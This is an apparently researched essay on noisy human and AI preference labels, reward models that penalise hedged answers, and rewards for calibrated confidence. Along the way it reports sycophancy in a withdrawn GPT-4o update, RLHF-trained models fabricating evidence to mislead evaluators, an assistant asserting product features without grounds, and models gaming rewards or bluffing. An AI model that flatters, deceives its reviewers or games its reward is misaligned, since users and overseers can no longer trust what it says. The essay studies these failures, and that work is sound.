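corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L(label) − e × L(flipped label)) / (1 − 2e)

With the correction, the contributions of wrong labels cancel on average over many labels, leaving the loss that correct labels would have produced. In the worked example, half of the labels are coin flips, so e = 0.25, and the correction turns the observed 65% into (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 80%, the correct value. But if the careless half always picked the confident answer, the same correction turns 40% into 30%. The score gap, which already had the wrong sign, roughly doubles from −0.41 to −0.85.

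The developer also has to know e. The guide suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real datasets, but estimates for HH-RLHF range from under 5% for clear mislabeling to Cleanlab's 39%. Using 39% in the example would turn the observed 65% into an impossible 118%. As e approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and the correction becomes unusable.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids estimating the flip rate e by using losses for which L(label) + L(flipped label) is constant. Random flips then rescale the average loss and add a constant, so the same model remains the best as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. One of its tests flipped 10% to 40% of the labels on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit usually won. This kind of loss protects the majority's ranking against random errors but doesn't correct that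 ranking if the majority is wrong.

Other methods flip or drop suspect pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher. On separate pairs that GPT-4 had also labeled, GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models scored the chosen answer highest relative to the rejected one, but for only 16.4% of the 500 at the opposite extreme. Flipping the labels of the most suspect 20% of the training data made those pairs useful for training.

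However, all ten models learned from the same labels. If most of those labels favor confident mistakes, the suspect pairs will be the ones where a rater chose the careful answer, and flipping them would remove the last evidence against that bias. GPT-4's agreement is reassuring only if GPT-4 doesn't have the same bias.

**Weighting raters by agreement** can also favor careless raters. If half of the raters flip coins, attentive raters agree with a randomly chosen colleague 59% of the time and coin flippers do so 50% of the time, so attentive raters rightly receive more weight. But if half always pick the confident answer, those raters agree with a random colleague 60% of the time and attentive raters only 44%, so the careless raters receive more weight. Basing weights on items with known answers can avoid this if some of those items have a confident but wrong answer. Any filter can also change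 whose judgment counts. In one case, removing inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm.

The method that Pan and colleagues propose, SelectiveRM, uses **optimal transport**, the mathematics of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
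2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer.
3. The program matches labeled answers to predictions. A match costs more if the texts differ or if the label and the predicted score disagree. The program has to match only a set share of the data, so it leaves out the most expensive cases.
4. The reward model learns from the matched data, and the process repeats.

The best share of labels to keep was roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer still needs some idea of how noisy the labels are. In tests with artificially flipped labels, ordinary training had an average squared error of 0.083 on HelpSteer, and SelectiveRM reduced it to 0.063. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error was 0.089 with ordinary training and 0.057 with SelectiveRM. The best of 15 older methods achieved most of the same improvement, reaching 0.066 and 0.062. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when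 errors follow a pattern as consistent as the correct labels. A habit of choosing confident answers is such a pattern, and SelectiveRM would probably discard the careful raters' labels as outliers.

The table applies several remedies to the worked example, where the correct score gap is 1.39:

| Remedy | Half flip coins | Half always pick the confident answer | Half share a sincere mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
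| None | 0.62 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.49 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Corrected loss, e = 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Drop all minority labels | Right order, gap too large | Wrong order, gap too large | Wrong order, gap too large |
| Remove every careless rater | 1.39 | 1.39 | −0.41 |

Correcting a shared mistake takes labels from people who don't share it. A few may be enough to reveal a reversed order. If experts prefer the careful answer 80% of the time, at least 12 of 20 expert labels will favor it in 99% of samples. If they prefer it only 40% of the time, that result will occur in only about 6% of samples. But the developer must already suspect the problem to choose the right 20 pairs.

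### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

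OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company says each change may have contributed. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company says it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A thumbs-up takes a second, and ChatGPT doesn't ask users to check an answer before rating it. Most of these users were probably sincere, and many may have been attentive. But if they tended to like answers that agreed with them, their ratings would have had the same effect as the directional habit in the worked example. Accidental and random clicks largely cancel out across a very large number of users, while a shared preference still affects the total.

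Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That user test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it probably shared the weakness of the feedback used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called the decision "the wrong call" and said it would add such a test and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the user data looked good.

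This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the weight of the thumbs signal or compare model versions with and without it. It supports the claim that quick feedback can push a model in a bad direction, but it isn't enough to estimate how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### Fewer random errors, more shared ones

AI judges don't get tired or click through pairs without reading them to finish a shift. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", in contrast to synthetic preference data. Several studies support at least part of this rule.

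*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 matched the majority view of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But GPT-4's labels varied much less, scoring 0.1 compared with 0.35 for people. Since GPT-4 disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with one another, but its labels vary less, more of its disagreement must be systematic. To make their AI judges behave more like people, the researchers had to flip 25% of the labels at random.

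Dubois and colleagues also trained language models on each kind of label and had people compare their outputs with those of a reference model. The model trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels 50%, and the one trained on deliberately noisy AI labels 43%. Less noise seems to have helped, but the human labels produced the best model. These were 2023 systems, so the ranking may not hold for current judges.

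Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labeled example costs about $1.30, while one that AI models write and label costs one or two cents. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well as any of the human datasets. With $13,000 of human data, two of three models beat the best result from AI data on helpfulness, but none did on summarization.

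Their labeling model judged each pair 32 times, and on average 92% of its votes on helpfulness matched its majority verdict. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't show that the verdict reflects human preferences. A majority of 32 votes removes most of the random variation, but it doesn't remove any tendency the model has to choose confident answers. Another AI model scored the final results, so a bias shared by both models would have counted as quality. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the second model agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with another 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

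Using several different AI judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were worth only 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

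Those three models still made fewer mistakes in total, so they were the better source of labels on that test. On a set of safety comparisons, their average accuracy was only 71%, and the correlation was 0.60. With labels like these, a developer who keeps only the pairs on which all the judges agree could still keep many that the judges all mislabeled.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared AI judges with people on three language tasks, each with 100 human labels per item. Nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8. On one task, the AI judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those 319. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote on that task. Across all tasks, neither that method nor accuracy-based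 weighting recovered more than 11% of the accuracy that the judges lost by sharing errors.

The comparison with people is less conclusive than it looks, because Kohli used the human majority as the correct answer, so an AI judge that avoided a common misconception would be marked wrong. The finding about AI judges doesn't depend entirely on this choice, since nine judges were also worth only two independent votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

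The wording of a prompt can create shared errors too. Wu asked AI models to choose between two answers and then pressed them to switch. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%. A labeling prompt wouldn't normally apply such pressure, but a phrase that hints at the expected answer could push thousands of labels in the same direction.

Mixing different kinds of judges can recover some independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so greater independence doesn't always justify adding less accurate judges. *JABER* (2026) instead tracks two explanations for agreement as judgments arrive, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias.

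Human labels can also correct AI ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a large set of AI labels with a smaller set of human labels, which it uses to reduce the AI judge's bias. This method outperformed simply mixing the two sets. But it treats the human labels as clean, so if the human labelers all misremember the number of electors, the correction will teach the model their mistake.

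## Whether reward models prefer confident answers to careful ones

If enough careless raters pick whichever answer sounds more confident, a reward model can learn to score confident mistakes above careful answers. Many reward models do score answers this way. It is hard to tell whether careless raters are the cause, because diligent raters can produce the same preference without making any mistakes.

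### The order a sound reward model should follow

Suppose a user asks how many electoral votes a US presidential candidate needs to win. The correct number is 270. Here are four possible answers, from best to worst:

1. "The answer is 270."
2. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 270."
3. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 250."
4. "The answer is 250."

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, argue that a reward model capable of judging the subject should score answers in this order. They write it as

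r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

where r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is an expression of uncertainty.

In this order, a hedge lowers the score of a correct answer and raises the score of a wrong one, so a reward model can't get the order right by favoring or penalizing all hedges. It has to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. The order also doesn't specify the size of the gaps between scores, so anyone designing a reward for well-calibrated answers has to choose them.

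### How five reward models scored hedges

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers, covering grade-school math, academic subjects, factual knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. Four of the models were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. The fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The hedge was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table shows averages across the four sets:

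| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

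A sound reward model would be close to 100% in the first two columns. Instead, all five usually scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged one when the hedge was the only difference. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of factual questions, where it favored the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Accuracy here means how often a reward model scores the correct answer above a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the ranking at the time, adding a seven-word hedge lowered accuracy from about 73% to 46%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

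The penalty for hedging also depended little on what the reward model could judge. On questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got right, it rightly scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the question set. On questions it got wrong, where hedging would have been more appropriate, it still scored the direct version higher 87% to 100% of the time.

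The test used only one fairly strong hedge, so it doesn't show how the models score answers with "probably" or a stated margin of error. The hedged version is also longer, and Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models often give long answers lower scores, so length might account for a little of the penalty. All the questions had definite answers, unlike many that people ask chatbots.

### Removing the penalty

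A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and calculates the score from that. Fein and colleagues averaged the states for hedged answers and for direct ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that component from every state before calculating the score:

new state = h − (p · h)p

where h is the original state and p has length 1. The reward model needs no retraining.

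After this change, hedging a correct answer lowered the four newer models' accuracy by less than 2 points, and DeBERTa was slightly more accurate with the hedge than without it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty for hedging apparently wasn't helping the models judge answers there.

The correction mostly made the models less sensitive to hedges, without getting them to rank answers correctly. Hedged wrong answers now beat direct wrong answers 46% to 70% of the time, up from 5% to 34% but still far from 100%. The models did become more discriminating, since they favored directness more on questions they got right than on those they got wrong.

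Fein and colleagues also added a label, "confidence: low", "medium" or "high", to correct answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on the questions the models could judge correctly. The highest correlation before any correction was 0.35, out of a possible 1. Removing the confidence direction raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correction seems to have removed useful information along with the bias.

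*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats confidence as one of several surface features that can sway a reward model. Editing the final scoring step of five other reward models to rely less on such features raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 to 18.0 points on three tests. The edits also covered features such as length and flattery, so we can't tell from these gains how much confidence mattered.

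### What earlier studies had found

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a test of how a DeBERTa reward model scored different openings to the answer to "What is the capital of X?" On average, plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that weakened the claim, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86. Fein and colleagues tested the same model two years later with complete answers and confirmed that it penalizes hedges. A hedge reduced the accuracy of all four newer models they tested by more than twice as much.

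The plain opening scored higher than the emphatic one, so the reward model didn't simply favor stronger claims. But readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment in the same paper, 25 people saw only the opening of an answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain and emphatic openings almost 90% of the time, and on weakened ones only about 10%.

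*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared how reward models rated two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. The correlation of 0.35 that Fein and colleagues report suggests that some newer reward models connect confidence with correctness, though only loosely.

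Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied human raters. They used hidden instructions to make language models sound authoritative or cautious, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers, and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

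Assertiveness also correlated with quality ratings (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Fein and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show whether today's raters have the same weakness.

### What happens to the people who judge the trained model

A language model trained on flawed scores could also learn to mislead human reviewers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

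The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per item, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model based on human judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
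| Reading | Reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Whether the code passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 in programming, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. On the reading task, the trained model fabricated more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, its faulty code was harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote.

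The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* raises serious objections to that paper's training setup. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The language model received only a short piece of the passage, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that piece didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the model could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing.

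The critics reran the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or the human evaluation, though they note that the programming setup also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

In the version on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators with limited time can't check long documents either. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in practice.

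The evaluators approved more wrong answers, and nothing in the critique contradicts that. Given the critique, though, the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary training, where a model can often earn a higher score by being right. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can check the facts, and some real rating tasks come close to that situation.

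### Measuring indifference to truth

A model can also make a false claim because it has the facts wrong, or because its claims don't depend much on the facts. This is close to the distinction between honest error and carelessness in a rater. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure the difference in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

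Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The belief is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to the option "true" when the researchers ask it the question in multiple-choice form. The claim is 1 if the model's answer to the user affirms the statement and 0 if it denies it. A model that sincerely reports mistaken beliefs scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because the claims of both depend on their beliefs. A model whose claims have no connection to its beliefs scores 1.

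Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A user asks an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature, and the assistant knows that the cheapest product has the feature, knows that it doesn't, or has no information. The researchers compared language models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3-8b, told the user that the product had the feature:

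| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is the purest case of careless assertion, because the assistant had no grounds for any claim. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after training.

The index treats the probability of a single multiple-choice option as the model's belief, which is weak evidence, and rewording the question could change that probability. The index also does not distinguish indifference to the truth from a low standard of proof. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.5, the index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.02, the index rises to 0.76, even though every claim still depends on a belief. Liang and colleagues found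 that training increased positive claims most where belief was low, which is what a lower standard would produce. Claims made under a lower standard are still careless, but the remedy might be different.

An AI judge also checked for particular kinds of misleading language, such as true statements chosen to mislead. These became much more common in the shop, but rose by only about 8% to 10% in a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios. People barely agreed on what counted, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the AI judge matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time.

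One of those kinds, "weasel words", also increased. These are vague qualifiers, as in "studies suggest our product may help". Training for satisfaction can therefore add hedges that protect the speaker without telling the user anything.

### How far careless rating explains the pattern

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) assumes that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty, and argues that RLHF therefore produces confident fabrication. Better raters should solve much of the problem if the current ones do this because they aren't checking, but the evidence for that is weak.

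To check attention in their first study, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers in which one had been written for a different question. The crowdworkers rated that answer lower more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. Wen and colleagues measured effort directly. Their readers used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained. Their programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

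Neither result rules out carelessness. Noticing that an answer is off topic takes much less effort than checking its facts, so a rater could catch off-topic answers and still judge accuracy by tone. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. The readers used all the time the researchers allowed, but three minutes was too short for anyone to do the task carefully. Wen and colleagues measured effort while people evaluated the trained models, so their figures don't show how much effort went into the Chatbot Arena votes used for one of the reward models.

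### How careful raters could produce the same penalty

Hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones, so accurate labels can train a reward model to score them lower. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that when language models in 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, 53% of answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt.

Suppose each comparison pairs a confident answer with a hedged one, and their errors are independent. The confident answer alone is right in 36% of pairs, and the hedged answer alone in 15%. A rater who always picks the right answer would therefore choose the confident one in 71% of the pairs where exactly one answer is right. A reward model that can't check the facts would learn from these labels to count hedging against an answer. None of the labels is careless, so a filter for careless raters would remove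 none of them.

The lesson is correct in that dataset. It fails when the reward model compares two versions of the same answer, or when a language model learns to drop its hedges without becoming more accurate. I think this explanation is the most underrated.

Raters may also have good reason to like decisive answers, since the ideal order puts a direct correct answer above a hedged one. But a rater usually judges an answer once and never finds out what would have happened to someone who relied on it, so a preference label captures only the first impression. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge holds up better.

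Another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* found that an AI's confident errors can worsen people's later decisions about whether to rely on it. People played 50 rounds of a trivia game, deciding each time whether to rely on an AI's answer and then learning whether it was right. In the first 20 rounds, the AI gave one group five confident wrong answers and another group five hedged correct ones. In the later rounds, when the AI's confidence always matched its accuracy, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second 98%.

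### When a hedge deserves a lower score

Some hedges tell the reader very little. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. In their own tests of five commercial language models, the relationship between hedging and accuracy ranged from perfect to inverted. A rater who has learned that a model hedges at random is right to ignore its hedges and may reasonably prefer a shorter answer without them.

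Some developers penalize hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions. Because a model could avoid criticism by making every claim vague, the method penalizes uncertain phrases beyond a limit that depends on the caption's length. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to about 61% of its original value.

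But hedges are useful when they match the model's accuracy. In a version of the trivia game where they always matched, players made the right decision 97% of the time on questions whose answers they were unlikely to know. A penalty on empty or excessive hedging is therefore defensible, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized even a single hedge, including when the answer was wrong.

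### Pretraining and the reward model itself

*Relying on the Unreliable* gives some evidence that the preference for confidence doesn't come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF used more weakening phrases than emphatic ones, and models with RLHF did the opposite.

However, that evidence concerns the answers language models write, and a reward model could still inherit a bias from the language model it is built on. Fein and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both start from Llama 3.1, but their developers trained them differently. On one set of factual questions, the Skywork model favored the hedged wrong answer 8% of the time and the AllenAI model 63%. Their later training therefore made a large difference, whatever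 they inherited from Llama. That training can reflect more than human raters' judgments. According to the paper behind the Skywork models, people and AI curated the preference data together, so some of the penalty for hedging may have come from AI judgments.

A reward model can also exaggerate a weak pattern in its labels. *Relying on the Unreliable* examines four preference datasets of the kind used to train the DeBERTa model, at least one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, so an answer with a hedge was the chosen one about 47% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those odds correspond to a score gap of only about 0.1, but the reward model scored plain openings 5.9 points above hedged ones. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because real answers differ in many ways besides the hedge and the test used only openings. Still,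 a difference this large makes it hard to believe that the reward model simply reproduced its raters' dislike of hedges.

The first reading experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how a reward model can fail even with careful raters. The labels came from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. But the reward model didn't have access to the passage, so it could learn only which arguments sounded like the ones those people had accepted.

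Leng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the reward model affects the language model's output. They trained language models on the same prompts with either an ordinary reward model or one adjusted to favor confidence that matched the quality of the answer. Training with the adjusted reward model made the language models' stated confidence more accurate. The adjustment used existing preference data with randomly assigned confidence scores and needed no new human labels.

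### What a direct test would need

None of these studies links measured rater effort to a reward model's penalty on hedging. Hosking and colleagues checked raters' attention but didn't train a reward model on the results, and Fein and colleagues measured the penalty without measuring the effort behind the labels. Direct evidence that careless raters cause the penalty would have to come from labels for which rater effort was recorded.

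A researcher could randomly assign raters to work either under a tight time limit or with enough time and pay to check sources. Random assignment matters because naturally careful people may also have different tastes. Both groups would judge the same pairs, including some with a hedged correct answer and a direct wrong one. The researcher would then train a reward model on each group's labels and measure the penalty as Fein and colleagues did. If carelessness is the main cause, the penalty should be much smaller in the model trained on labels from the group with more time.

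If the hedged answers in the pairs are wrong more often than the direct ones, both reward models could learn to distrust hedges, and the effect of raters' effort would be hard to see. Half of the raters in each condition should therefore see a set of pairs in which hedged and direct answers are right equally often. If the penalty for hedging disappears in that set even with rushed raters, the problem comes from which answers the developer chose to compare.

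A smaller study could start with the labels alone, since training the reward models would take thousands of them. If raters with enough time chose the hedged correct answer 80% of the time and rushed raters chose it 65% of the time, about 140 independent labels from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

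## Rewards and labels that give credit for care

Developers can change what earns the reward, whatever causes reward models to penalize hedges. One option is to mark each answer right or wrong against a known solution instead of asking people which answer they prefer. This removes any credit for a confident tone, but a lucky guess earns as much reward as a checked fact.

### Why a right-or-wrong mark rewards guessing

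When a model states how many electoral votes a candidate needs to win, it can have good or poor grounds for its answer, and the answer can be right or wrong:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounds | Finds 270 in an official source | Repeats a misprint from a usually reliable almanac |
| Poor grounds | Guesses 270 | Guesses 250 |

A right-or-wrong mark gives 1 point to both answers in the "right" column and 0 to both in the "wrong" column. The rows differ in care, which does not affect the mark.

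Guessing also scores better than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. For this reason, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff on exams. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

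*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, reports that the vast majority of popular tests of language models use right-or-wrong grading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

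### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right will earn an average of

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set

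L = t / (1 − t)

If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. The table shows the average score for answering at different thresholds:

| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | 50% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

A single well-grounded mistake is still penalized as heavily as a reckless one. With t at 0.75, repeating the almanac's misprint and guessing 250 both lose 3 points. The difference appears only over many questions. A model that relies on a source that is right 95% of the time earns an average of 0.8 points per question, while one that guesses with a 30% chance of being right loses an average of 1.8.

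Kalai and colleagues tested a simple precaution on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they conflicted. This resembles showing a rater the same pair twice, and it misses mistakes that the model repeats. For Gemini 3 Pro, the precaution cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%, as inferred from the published scores. With the precaution, the model does worse on accuracy alone, but if each error carried a 3-point penalty, its score would rise from −0.13 to 0.34.

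The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty because the right threshold depends on the stakes. For example, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. They acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold, and that a choice between answering and abstaining excludes hedged answers such as "I would guess 270".

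### Scoring stated confidence

A model that states its confidence as a probability can express more than an answer or an abstention. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% or 30% earns 0.27.

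This reward is closely related to the penalty for guessing. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging over every threshold t from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one. The model counts as answering whenever its stated confidence c is above t. To keep the penalties finite, we can rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Averaging over all thresholds and doubling the result gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the same reward.

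The balance between the two parts matters a great deal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small language models with a range of rewards. The table shows how often one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered medium-difficulty questions correctly. BigMath and DeepMath are math datasets, and the HotpotQA questions came with some of their source texts removed:

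| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect result by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, because it correctly predicts that its answer is wrong. If a correct answer also adds 1 point, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct scores p² on average, which is never below zero. But if the Brier score counts double, the average becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being correct then scores −0.12 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence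 of 0.

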